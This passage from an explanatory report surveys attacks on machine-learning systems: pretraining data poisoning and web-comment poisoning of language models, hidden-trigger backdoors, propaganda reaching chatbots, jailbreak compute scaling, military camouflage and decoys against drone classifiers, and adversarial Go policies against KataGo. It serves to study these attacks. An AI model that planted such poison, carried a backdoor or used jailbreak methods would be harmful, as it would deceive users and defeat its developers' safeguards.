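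The share of poisoned data does seem to matter for general damage. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different fractions of a model's pretraining text and measured how much worce it became at predicting clean text. The loss grew roughly as a power of the poisoned fraction. A smooth theory predicts a power of 2, so a tenth of the poison would do a hundredth of the damage. The measured powers weren't whole numbers, and the researchers' theory, which gives rare examples more influence, allows powers below 2. With a power below 2, a little poison would do more harm than the smooth theory predicts.

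### Poison on the open web

Anyone can publish text that a model may later learn from. Some activists openly want to make chatbots useless this way, according to TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*. But developers filter web pages before training, which keeps much of what an attacker publishes from ever reaching a model.

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much planted text would reach the training data if the attacker posted comments on other people's websites. They examined 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and found comment sections on 3.4 per cent. In a simulation of the remaining steps, about 72 per cent of the planted comments survived text extraction, and 5.5 per cent of those survived the filters for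 quality and language. Multiplying the three figures gives 0.13 per cent, or about one page in 750.

That is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in one large training set. Graf and colleagues calculate that an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages to get text into 250 training documents. But their comments averaged only 37.5 words, while the documents in the 2025 study averaged 1,680 tokens. So 250 comments would contain roughly a thirtieth as much poisoned text, and nobody has shown that this would be enough. The researchers also posted nothing on real sites, many of which may block automated comments. Advertisements worked poorly because their content doesn't appear in the text that developers extract.

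Graf and colleagues then tested whether poisoned data could cause an error that the attacker chose. They trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault, and measured how often the models preferred the favoured company. A score near 50 per cent means no preference. The table shows the results for the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, by the share of its pretraining tokens that were poisoned.

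| | No poison | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 52.5% | 63.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
| After post-training on clean data | 51.3% | 53.6% | 54.6% | 54.0% |

Even a tiny amount of poison clearly biased the pretrained model, but post-training removed most of the effect. The smallest model kept about 40 per cent of this bias, and larger models kept less. In Hu's experiment, by contrast, larger models kept more of the hidden trigger. The two studies used different models, poison and measures, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

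### Propaganda and chatbots

Some propaganda sites may already be publishing material intended for chatbots. The best-known group suspected of this is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin claims in many languages. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated the network's false claims in 33 per cent of their answers. NewsGuard tested 15 claims and worded its questions in three ways, one of which imitated a user who wanted to spread disinformation.

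Later that year, Alyukov and colleagues argued in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review* against the claim that Russia was successfully manipulating chatbots. They asked four chatbots their own questions and found that 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claims were disputed. The references came mainly in answers about obscure subjects that reliable sources had hardly covered, and the researchers attributed them to this lack of coverage.

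The choice of questions probably explains much of the gap between 33 and 5 per cent. A tester who starts from the network's own false claims, and sometimes asks for help spreading them, will get more bad answers than one who asks what ordinary users might ask. Both audits are also too old to show how chatbots behave in late 2026.

In August 2025 NewsGuard found that chatbots repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. It attributed the rise partly to web search and partly to chatbots no longer declining to answer. Neither percentage shows that anyone poisoned a model, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and can repeat a false article that was never in their training data. Search seems the simpler explanation for much of the problem, and auditors could check by asking the same questions with search switched off.

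Propaganda could still affect training, especially in languages with little online text. Graf and colleagues point out that an attacker could more easily fill a large part of the web in such a language. But most of the bias the researchers planted in English faded in post-training, so the number of articles a propaganda network publishes is a poor measure of its influence on chatbots.

### False patterns in peacetime

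An enemy can poison an army's surveillance data without breaking into its computers, by changing what the army observes. Suppose an army's program counts the vehicles that leave an enemy base each day. The count averages 40 with a standard deviation of 5, and the program raises an alarm when the count is more than three standard deviations above the average (above 55). The enemy then starts sending out about 100 vehicles on one day in ten and bringing them back.

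If the program learns from these days as well, the average rises to 46 and the standard deviation to about 18.7. The alarm now sounds only above 102, so an invading column of 100 vehicles would not set it off. The enemy has misled the program even though every count is accurate and the army correctly recorded each of the earlier trips as harmless.

A program that learns what is normal from peaceful examples alone may be especially easy to mislead. Kearns and Li studied learners that see examples of only one class. One of their proofs concerns rules that require certain yes-or-no features to have particular values. When learning such rules, a one-class learner can't guarantee an error below ε if an opponent controls at least ε/(n − 1) of the examples, where n is the number of features. With 101 features and an error of 10 per cent, the opponent needs to control only 0.1 per cent of the examples.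 This is another worst-case result, and a real opponent would find it hard to produce exactly the right examples.

Using the median would keep the program's estimate of a normal day close to 40, but the alarm would sound for every staged trip, more than 30 times a year. Officers would have to decide each time whether the alarm was real, and they might start to ignore it.

The deception has drawbacks for the enemy too. He has to pay for fuel and repairs, and he has to guess which activities the program monitors. Rehearsing a mobilisation also shows the army what one looks like.

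Military writers have considered poisoning, but there seems to be no publicly documented case of an armed force staging peacetime behaviour to mislead a machine-learning system. Strom's (2021) thesis for the US Marine Corps staff college, *Negative, suppression is VOID*, compared poisoning with evasion as ways to deceive an enemy's AI and tested both on simulated data. A real case would be hard to recognise, because armies also hold exercises for ordinary reasons, and a program could learn a misleading idea of normal activity from these without anyone intending it.

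The closest precedent involves human analysts. Egypt held repeated exercises near the Suez Canal before it attacked Israel in October 1973, and Israeli intelligence mistook the final build-up for another exercise. Israeli intelligence also believed that Egypt wouldn't go to war without better aircraft, so it might have misread the build-up even without the earlier exercises.

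## What has happened when armed forces tried to mislead machine classifiers?

Russia appears to have tried several ways of misleading the machine vision in Ukrainian weapons since 2023, but nobody has published measurements of their effect on a classifier. The clearest examples of failure come from trials, where the testers knew what was in front of the camera and could count the mistakes. In war, the military using a classifier keeps its results secret, and an opponent who disguises a target rarely finds out why a drone flew past it.

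A photograph of a disguised lorry shows only that someone attempted a deception. To know whether it worked, we would have to compare how the classifier classified disguised and undisguised lorries.

Evidence that a deception worked is easier to get when the target is a person. An October 2026 article in War on the Rocks describes a fake radio call that a soldier on the Ukrainian side made at Pokrovsk in January 2025. The soldier pretended to be calling for help from a trench that the Russians might already have taken. Two minutes later, a drone's thermal camera showed two soldiers coming out of a bunker to check the trench, so the Russians had heard the call and reacted. The soldier now runs a company that makes decoys, but concedes that their effect on automated classifiers is "not an observed result". The admission is credible because it goes against the soldier's commercial interest.

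### Dummy tanks in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day air campaign against Yugoslavia in 1999, the Yugoslav army put out dummy tanks and guns made of materials such as wood, canvas and plastic sheeting. It heated some of them to attract infrared sensors. NATO's aircrews mostly stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid air defences, and they bombed some of the dummies. NATO announced that September that it had hit 93 tanks. Newsweek reported in May 2000 that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found 14 destroyed tanks.

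Decoys probably explain only part of that gap, because the Yugoslav army could tow away damaged tanks and aircrews could report the same tank twice. Pilots and analysts, rather than a machine classifier, looked at the infrared pictures and decided what was a tank. Kosovo is therefore good evidence that cheap dummies can fool trained people who look through sensors from a distance, but it is not direct evidence about software.

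### Tyres on bombers

Around August 2023, Russia began laying old tyres over the wings and fuselages of parked bombers and strike aircraft. Newdick (2026), in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*, reproduces a satellite picture of a Tu-95MS bomber covered in tyres. His publication, The War Zone, had suggested that the tyres were meant to confuse missiles and drones that find a target by matching the camera's view to stored images. Such weapons may not contain a trained classifier.

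Newdick treats a remark by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, as confirmation. The transcript, CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), supports a weaker conclusion. Moore gave a "classic unclassified example": many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising a plane from above once someone puts tyres on its wings. She didn't mention Russia in that passage, name a model or give an error rate. She was explaining why soldiers need to be able to retrain their own models when an enemy changes its methods.

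Moore's command was testing computer-vision models at the time, so her remark is decent evidence that tyres can confuse some of them. But it doesn't show that any weapon missed a Russian bomber because of tyres. Any air force could check whether tyres can confuse such models by putting them on a retired aircraft and photographing it from above, and some may have done so without publishing the results.

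Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines at its bases, apparently to lure missiles onto empty concrete, according to RFE/RL. Newdick adds that Russia shaded warships based in Crimea to break up their silhouettes. In these cases too, pictures of the paint don't show whether it worked.

### Striped lorries

In late May 2026, pictures began to circulate of Russian army lorries painted in bold light and dark patterns. Some had zebra stripes and others had swirling, leaf-like shapes, and the paint covered even the wheels. Ukraine had recently stepped up its drone attacks on supply traffic as far as 200 kilometres behind the front. Its drones included the US-made Hornet, which reportedly costs $6,000. An operator selects an object, which the software may have flagged, and the Hornet flies into it.

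Two outside specialists told RFE/RL that the paint could work. Russian lorries in a detector's training pictures are likely to be forest green, and some will carry the "Z" symbol of the invasion. Geert De Cubber of the Military Academy of Belgium said the new patterns would "certainly have an effect" on the detector if they were missing from those pictures. Todd Humphreys of the University of Texas at Austin agreed, and expected the effect to last until developers had retrained the detector on thousands of pictures of painted vehicles, after which Russia could change the paint.

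Their argument is the same one about weak features as in the tank example. Stripes greatly change a lorry's colour and texture, but not its size, rough outline or position on a road. Neither specialist claimed to have tested how heavily the software in Ukraine's drones relies on each of these features.

Ukrainian analysts were more dismissive, saying that this kind of paint makes practically no sense against machine vision, the news agency UNIAN reported. They argued that "dazzle" patterns, which the British navy introduced in the First World War to make a ship's course, speed and distance harder to judge, worked only for large ships a long way off. Defense Express, a Ukrainian defence publication, added that a vehicle's paint would not affect thermal cameras. According to SOFX, Defense Express expected the stripes to do little if a lorry ended up in a drone operator's sights, and thought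 an operator with a thermal camera might not even notice them.

The argument from history is weak because Humphreys's explanation doesn't require the paint to do what it did in 1917. Stripes that do nothing to disguise a lorry's speed could still stop a program from recognising the lorry, because the program depends on different cues from a submarine captain's.

The argument about thermal cameras is stronger, but it applies only to drones that carry one and to software that uses its images. The cameras also make a cheap drone more expensive. War on the Rocks puts a small attack drone with a thermal camera at about $2,500 in 2024, while the commander of Ukraine's drone forces says mass production has cut the price of the basic drone to $400, without its special sensor or explosives. The effect will also depend on how the software combines thermal and ordinary images, and on whether the paint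 reduces the heat that a lorry gives off, according to an expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026).

A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology initiative, told RFE/RL that a person always authorises drone strikes. A person can easily recognise a lorry despite the paint, and in ordinary light a striped lorry is more conspicuous than a green one, so the stripes help Ukraine if the operator is watching the video. But Newdick points out that the paint is probably meant to work earlier, while the software is still searching for targets. If the operator looks only at objects that the software flags, they will never consider a lorry that it misses.

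The paint could help Ukraine in another way. Newdick notes that developers could train a drone to look for the patterns, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them. Another analyst, Marijan, warns in a France 24 article that a system trained too heavily on one pattern might also flag a similar-looking logo on a civilian vehicle.

The stripes probably hid some lorries from some ordinary cameras for a while. Ukraine could find out how many by comparing how often its software flagged striped and plain lorries in footage from a single road, and it may well have done so. Brave1's spokesman said that the Russians were "continuously testing new camouflage" and that Ukraine was adapting too, but he wouldn't discuss specifics.

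### Mannequins by the road

In November 2026, UNN's *Russians have begun placing soldier mannequins in the temporarily occupied territories* described fake firing positions along roads in occupied Ukraine. Photographs showed pickup trucks carrying mannequins in uniforms and helmets beside mock machine guns, in imitation of the mobile teams Russia uses to shoot at drones. A Ukrainian monitoring channel reported more mannequins in small shelters and dugouts along the highways.

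UNN, a Ukrainian news agency relaying a report in The Moscow Times, thought the mannequins were probably there to distract drones with machine vision, but said there was no reliable data on whether they worked. It is also unclear whether they were meant to fool a machine or a person. Black-and-white stripes would be an odd way to hide a lorry from a person, which suggests they were aimed at machines, but a mannequin with a gun could fool either, and might work just by persuading a drone operator to choose another road.

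### Two detectors that failed in trials

The best-known trial comes from Squad X, a programme run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA to give small infantry units better sensors and robots. Paul Scharre describes the trial in his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells the story. A squad of US Marines spent six days walking in front of a detector so that engineers could train it to recognise people. On the seventh day, the Marines tried to touch the robot carrying the detector without being detected.

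All eight Marines avoided detection. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked behind the branches of a fir tree. The detector had learned to recognise people walking, and the Marines knew this because they had supplied the training data. Few enemies will know this much about a detector's training data.

Scharre heard the story from Phil Root, who was in a position to know, since DARPA (2018) names him as the manager of Squad X. But his account is an anecdote, and it doesn't give the detector's success rate against people who walked normally, so we can't tell how much the tricks reduced that rate. Eight people are also a small sample. Even if each had independently faced a 31 per cent chance of detection, all eight would have got through about one time in twenty. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial was no guide to what AI could do by 2023.

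In 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program that failed, although no opponent caused the failure. Engineers first gave it views of a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle, then data from another sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles. It was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*.

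Simpson was more worried that the program had reported 90 per cent confidence. An officer who trusted that figure would expect 10 wrong answers in every 100 but get 75. Simpson blamed the training data. But the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so we can't say how much of the failure came from the angle alone.

This was ordinary distribution shift, since nobody in Simpson's test was trying to mislead the classifier. But the result suggests that an enemy might make a classifier much less accurate with similar changes. He can't choose the angle from which a satellite or drone looks at him, but he can tilt a launcher, park it against a wall or put it among others.

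### Hiding a Jeep from a drone

Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable vehicle from AI (*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). They imagined an army that searches with cameras, radar and intercepted radio traffic, and has people review whatever its software detects.

The first test, run on a computer, used a simple classifier that labelled small photographs correctly 73 per cent of the time. An attacker who knew everything about the classifier could reduce its accuracy to 8 per cent, and one who knew neither its design nor its training data could still reduce it to 18 per cent. Secrecy therefore gave the defender little protection, at least in this small test.

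Patches that fool a detector in digital tests can fail in the field because the camera can't resolve their pattern. Zhang and colleagues drove a Jeep around a site with buildings, dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it from heights of up to 400 feet. They designed printed patches to confuse three detectors, using complete knowledge of each. In digital tests, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. On the real Jeep and on the ground beside it, they disrupted the detectors only below about 100 feet, because the camera couldn't resolve the pattern from higher up.

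For surveillance from much farther away, the researchers estimate that an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields. That might be possible around a fixed site but not on a moving vehicle. They add that in video at about 30 frames a second, even a patch that worked 99 per cent of the time would let the detector find the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds. This is only an average, and neighbouring frames are almost identical, so a patch might work for a full minute and then fail for half a second.

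The 100-foot limit is also less reassuring now than it was in 2022, because small attack drones often fly low and have to come close to hit a target. Russia's stripes are broader than the details of a printed patch, so a camera can pick them out from higher up. But no one has shown that the stripes were designed to fool a particular detector, and at any height they may confuse one much less than a patch would.

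Zhang and colleagues simulated small metal reflectors, which show up as bright spots on radar. Placing them on top of vehicles cut a detector's score from 57 to 32 per cent, while scattering them at random made no difference. Retraining brought the score back to 56 per cent. Reflectors are cheap and easy to carry, but a cluster of bright spots would draw attention to the place the enemy wants to hide.

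The researchers also tried to disguise voices from a program that identifies speakers of Mandarin. It was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings.

| Change to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Lower volume | 75% |
| Distortion computed to fool speech software | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lower sampling rate | 32% |

Lowering the sampling rate means recording the sound at fewer points per second. A cut of 10 per cent did serious damage, although people couldn't hear the difference. The comparison puts the computed distortion at a disadvantage, because its designers made it to fool programs that transcribe speech rather than identify speakers. Still, two of the three crude methods were more effective and far easier to use.

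Zhang and colleagues conclude that computed attacks to hide objects are less of a risk to the US military than academic research implies, since an enemy usually has cheaper and more practical methods. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly argues that someone with access to a military network would often find it easier to attack the AI by ordinary hacking. These findings make printed patches less of a concern, but the alternatives, such as the net in the tank example, are still a threat.

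### The arithmetic of decoys

The RAND team studied only hiding and left decoys for later work. Decoys may be the more serious problem for a detector that searches for something rare, because it produces many false alarms even when nobody tries to deceive it.

Suppose an army scans 10,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. Its detector flags 95 per cent of launchers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. It will flag 0.95 × 50 = 47.5 launchers on average, and 0.01 × 9,950 = 99.5 other vehicles. The share of alerts that are right is therefore

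47.5/(47.5 + 99.5) = 32 per cent.

The enemy now adds 200 decoys, and the detector takes 80 per cent of them for launchers. That makes another 160 false alerts, so the share falls to

47.5/(47.5 + 99.5 + 160) = 15 per cent.

The detector still finds launchers as well as it did before, and it makes no new mistakes about ordinary vehicles. An army that tested it on old footage without decoys would see no change in its performance.

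Suppose the army can investigate only 100 alerts and picks them at random. It would find about 32 launchers without decoys and about 15 with them, so the decoys save about 17. Investigating the alerts with the highest confidence scores first might help, unless the decoys look more like typical launchers than the real ones do. The enemy could arrange this by putting nets over the real launchers and leaving the decoys in the open.

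Engineers would naturally try to reduce false alarms. They might cut them tenfold, so that the detector flags only 0.1 per cent of ordinary vehicles.

| False alarms on ordinary vehicles | Alerts that are right, no decoys | Alerts that are right, 200 decoys |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 32% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 83% | 22% |

The improvement is very large in peacetime but small when decoy launchers are present, because the decoys cause most of the remaining false alerts. Even if a detector never flagged an ordinary vehicle, only 23 per cent of its alerts would be right. To do better, it would have to tell decoys from launchers. If it flagged 20 per cent of the decoys instead of 80, 25 per cent of its alerts would be right, even if it still flagged 1 per cent of ordinary vehicles.

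The 80 per cent is an assumption, and no army has published the real figure. The enemy has an advantage in raising it, which Geist and Blumenthal (2019) describe in general terms in *Military Deception*. The deceiving side can study its own forces as closely as it likes, while the searchers have only noisy and possibly false data. For example, the enemy can photograph a decoy beside a real launcher and keep improving the decoy until his own detector confuses the two.

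A high-end inflatable vehicle costs $10,000 to $100,000, according to War on the Rocks, so 200 decoys would cost the enemy at least $2 million. If the army sent a $6,000 drone after each of the 160 decoys it flagged, it would waste $960,000. That is less than half of what the enemy spent, so the enemy would lose money if wasting drones were the decoys' only benefit. But if the army had only 100 drones, the decoys would save 17 launchers for about $118,000 each, and a launcher can cost millions.

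Decoys have a clearer cost advantage in the air. Since 2024, Russia has sent unarmed foam and wooden drones along with its armed Shaheds. These decoys carry a lens that makes them look similar to a Shahed on radar. War on the Rocks cites reports that half the drones in these swarms were decoys, at less than $10,000 apiece, while a Western interceptor missile costs at least several hundred thousand dollars. Defenders who fire at a decoy bear that cost whether it fooled a classifier, a radar operator or both. Shooting at a suspected decoy may even be rational if letting a real Shahed through would be worse.

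### What a human operator can catch

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said a person makes the final decision to strike, according to a report carried by Air Force Times. The spokesman for one of them, Aero Center, said this was to protect civilians. These companies have a reason to reassure the public, and RFE/RL notes that some experts think the Hornet can find and strike a target by itself.

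Human review can filter out many of the decoys that fool a detector. Suppose reviewers look at all 307 alerts in the example and approve 95 per cent of the real launchers, but only 25 per cent of the decoys and 5 per cent of the ordinary vehicles. They would approve about 45 launchers, 40 decoys and 5 ordinary vehicles, so half of the approved targets would be real, compared with 15 per cent of the alerts.

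Human reviewers don't see the launchers that the detector misses. If the enemy used paint or nets to reduce the detector's success rate from 95 to 50 per cent, 25 launchers would never reach a reviewer. Someone would have to look through the unflagged vehicles to find them, but the army bought the software because it had too few people to look at all 10,000. Requiring a human to authorise every strike therefore helps more against Russia's mannequins than against its striped lorries.

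How much human reviewers catch also depends on whether the trick that fools the program fools them too. A person would have noticed a cardboard box that moved and giggled. But the dummy tanks in Kosovo fooled people, and an enemy who expects both a program and a person to check a decoy can build it to fool both. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) describes military deception as aimed at human minds, at the machines people rely on, or at both. It also reports that US doctrine normally treats an enemy's sensors as a way to reach the person who makes the decisions.

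Reviewers can rely too much on the software. Someone who sees "90 per cent" beside a blurred shape may approve it, but Simpson's program showed that figure while it was wrong three times out of four. Cropsey, a US Air Force official, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can second-guess AI if its uses are narrow enough that they have a good idea of what the answer should look like. Second-guessing also takes time, and RFE/RL points out that a drone like the Hornet could let one operator watch over several aircraft at once. That would leave less time to check whether the gunner in the pickup truck is a mannequin.

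## Do more data, larger models or faster retraining solve the problem?

More data, larger models and faster retraining can all help against an opponent, but none of them has been enough so far. A detector can miss a disguised tank for two reasons. It may have been trained on too few pictures to learn what undisguised tanks usually look like, and more pictures reduce that error. Or the enemy may have made the tank look unlike the ones in the pictures, in which case more pictures of undisguised tanks won't help.

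### What more examples can fix

Both errors appear in the tank detector with 101 features if the army has to estimate each feature's average from labelled examples and uses the estimates as weights. An enemy who knows the weights then shifts every feature of his tanks by 0.3 in the direction that lowers the score.

| Labelled examples | Undisguised tanks caught | Disguised tanks caught |
|---|---|---|
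| 10 | 94% | 21% |
| 100 | 99.0% | 46% |
| 1,000 | 99.3% | 47% |
| Unlimited | 99.4% | 47% |

With ten examples, an army can score respectably on undisguised tanks, but its weights for the weak features are mostly noise, which the enemy exploits. More examples remove the noise, but after the first hundred they hardly improve the catch rate for disguised tanks. Even an army that knows the distribution perfectly misses more than half of the disguised tanks.

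Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied the noise problem by itself in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*. In their setting, each example has d features. The feature averages for one class are typically about 1 in size, some positive and some negative, and the other class has the same averages with the signs reversed. Each feature follows a bell curve around its average, with a standard deviation that can be as large as a constant times d^(1/4), so a single feature reveals very little about the class when d is large.

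Suppose there are 10,000 features, each with an average of +1 or −1 and a standard deviation of 5. A learner that sees one labelled example and uses that example's features as weights will be right on over 99.9 per cent of new cases. The weights have an average size of about 4.07, mostly because of noise. On ordinary cases the noise does little harm, because it raises the score through some features and lowers it through others. But an opponent who can shift each feature by 0.25 pushes every one against its weight, so the effects of the noise add up. The score of a typical case starts at about 10,000 and falls by 0.25 × 10,000 × 4.07, or about 10,200, so the learner is right less than half the time.

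Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n. In this example, three examples bring accuracy against the opponent back to about 99 per cent. For shifts of size ε up to a quarter, Schmidt and colleagues prove that a learner can keep its error under attack to 1 per cent with

n ≥ Cε²√d

examples, where C is a constant. (For very small shifts, one example is enough.) At the largest noise level they consider, they also prove that no method does much better than guessing with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, again up to a constant. A hundred times as many features therefore requires roughly ten times as many examples, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy.

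In this setting more data solves the problem, because a shift of 0.25 can't reverse a feature that averages 1. The tank detector's weak features average only 0.2, so a shift of 0.3 reverses them no matter how precisely the army has measured them. An army couldn't tell whether more data would help until it knew how large its features were compared with how far the enemy could shift them.

Knowing something about the attack can also replace data. Schmidt and colleagues examine a second setting, in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Classifiers that compute a weighted sum again need many more examples to withstand small shifts. But rounding each feature to the nearer of the two values before classifying removes small shifts, and one example is then enough. This may help explain why researchers made more progress with handwritten digits, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, than with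 colour photographs.

### Scaling up on photographs

Robust accuracy is accuracy after an opponent has made the most damaging change the threat model allows. Researchers estimate it with the strongest attacks they have. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs altered to be as damaging as possible. It classified almost all of the altered training pictures correctly, but only 47 per cent of altered test pictures, which was the best published result at the time. It classified about 87 per cent of ordinary test pictures correctly. The gap between training and test results on altered pictures suggests that a shortage of data was part of the problem.

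Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much this approach improves with more data and computing. They trained networks of eight sizes on up to 100 million artificial pictures, fitted curves to the results, and used the curves to plan a larger network. They trained that network on 500 million pictures, seven in eight of them artificial. It classified 73.71 per cent of pictures correctly when an attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8 out of 255, compared with about 71 per cent for the previous best. It classified 93.68 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly.

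Their curves level off at around 90 per cent. They estimate that even with unlimited pictures, reaching human performance by this method would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips. The exact figure is not very reliable, because it assumes tens of millions of times as much computing as their whole study used, and a better training method would change it. But it suggests that scaling up the same method is unlikely to close the gap.

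The 90 per cent ceiling is partly an artefact of the test. Three members of the research team tried to classify the 2,629 altered pictures that had fooled the best network, and the team judged that 727 no longer clearly showed what the label said, because the attack had blurred the object or made it look like something else. Without those pictures, the network scored 79.5 per cent and people scored about 96.5 per cent, on the generous assumption that people would have correctly classified every picture that the network did.

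Larger vision models cope much better with image changes that were not designed to fool them. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that a tenfold increase in parameters was associated with a fall of about 13 percentage points in the average failure rate. The rate ranged from nearly 50 per cent for a small older network to under 15 per cent for a very large one. Despite the paper's title, the average covers random noise, masks, added objects and standard sets of degraded or unusual pictures. None of these appears to involve a search for the change that would most harm a particular model's performance. The result therefore suggests that larger models handle snow and bad lighting better, but it gives little evidence of how they would perform against an opponent who has a copy of the model.

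### Larger language models

Attacks on language models show a similar difference between ordinary and hostile changes. *FLUKE* (2025) tested models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on reworded school mathematics problems, with no opponent involved. The measured effect of misspellings fell from 10 per cent for the smallest model to 2 per cent for both larger ones. The effect of negation was 22, 17 and 18 per cent, so the largest model did no better than the middle one.

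Making a model larger mainly increases the computing an attacker needs to make it misbehave. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) compared models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters under attacks meant to make them obey harmful requests. With an attack that searches for an effective string of text, the largest model took 20 times as much computing to break as the smallest. The ratio was only 2.8 with a set of tricks that need little computing, which an attacker who can choose his method will use. The attacks' overall success rates were similar at every size.

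Larger models aren't always harder to fool. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested three models that score the quality of text, with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, all trained on 26 million comparisons between answers. The 3-billion-parameter model was generally the hardest to fool, and attacks that insert sentences worked better on larger models. In *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025), an 11-billion-parameter model that handles both images and text lost much more accuracy in several runs than smaller text-only models from the same family. The attacks changed only the text, so the results don't show how well the model would handle altered images.

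According to *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), earlier work by Howe and colleagues found that larger models tend to be only slightly harder to attack. Training on attacks helped more clearly as models grew, but mostly against the type of attack used in training. Most of the models in these studies are far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, which might do better. But attackers can also buy more computing power, and *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) warns against drawing conclusions from tests that hold the attacker's computing power fixed. Adding more clean text also did not dilute the effect of the 250 poisoned documents.

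### Go programs that learned by playing themselves

These models may fail against opponents because they learned from data without an opponent in it. The board game Go offers a way to test this. Two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to surround territory and the other's stones. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned by playing against copies of itself and adjusting its network to win more often. Every training game therefore had an opponent that was trying to win, and KataGo could play as many games as its developers could pay for. In an idealised version of this method, called self-play, a program ends up with a strategy that no opponent can exploit.

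In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary program to beat a fixed copy of the Go program KataGo. The adversary could look up how KataGo's network would respond to any position but couldn't see its weights. It first learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ends the game. The researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

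The researchers repeated the attack against the corrected program. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the whole ring. KataGo often estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent until a move or so before the capture. Training this adversary took about 14 per cent as much computing as training KataGo.

KataGo also searches ahead before each move, and more search makes it stronger. The table shows how often the adversary won against the original KataGo, without the rule about passing.

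| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players with 4,096 steps per move. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move even on expensive home equipment. The adversary plays so badly that it loses to human amateurs. Yet a Go expert on the team learned its strategy from its games and won over 90 per cent of the time against a top-ranked KataGo program online. He even won after giving the program a head start of nine stones, which would normally make the program certain to win.

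KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 per cent of its practice games from ring positions. The old adversary soon stopped winning, but after further training it beat the improved program in 47 per cent of games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this defence and two others. The second defence was to train KataGo against an adversary, train the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeat the process for nine rounds. The third was to build a new Go program with a different type of network, in case the old type was causing the weakness.

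| Program under attack | Attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023, after practice on ring positions | Trick that makes it give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| The same | New ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024, after further practice | New ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Adversary from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% |
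| The same | New adversary trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| New type of network | New ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

All three defences failed against new attacks. The nine rounds did help against the earlier adversaries, to which the final KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games. The separately trained adversary also won only 4 per cent of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps, but training that adversary took less than 5 per cent of the computing used to train the program it attacked. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring that differed in size or in the arrangement of stones inside. People find all of them about equally easy to defend against, so KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning how to defend against rings in general.

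Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause of the weakness. A program that plays itself faces an opponent with the same blind spots, so if it doesn't know how to attack a ring, it doesn't learn to defend one. More games of the same kind would add little. Their evidence is indirect because they reached this view after ruling out the old type of network as the cause, so other explanations remain possible.

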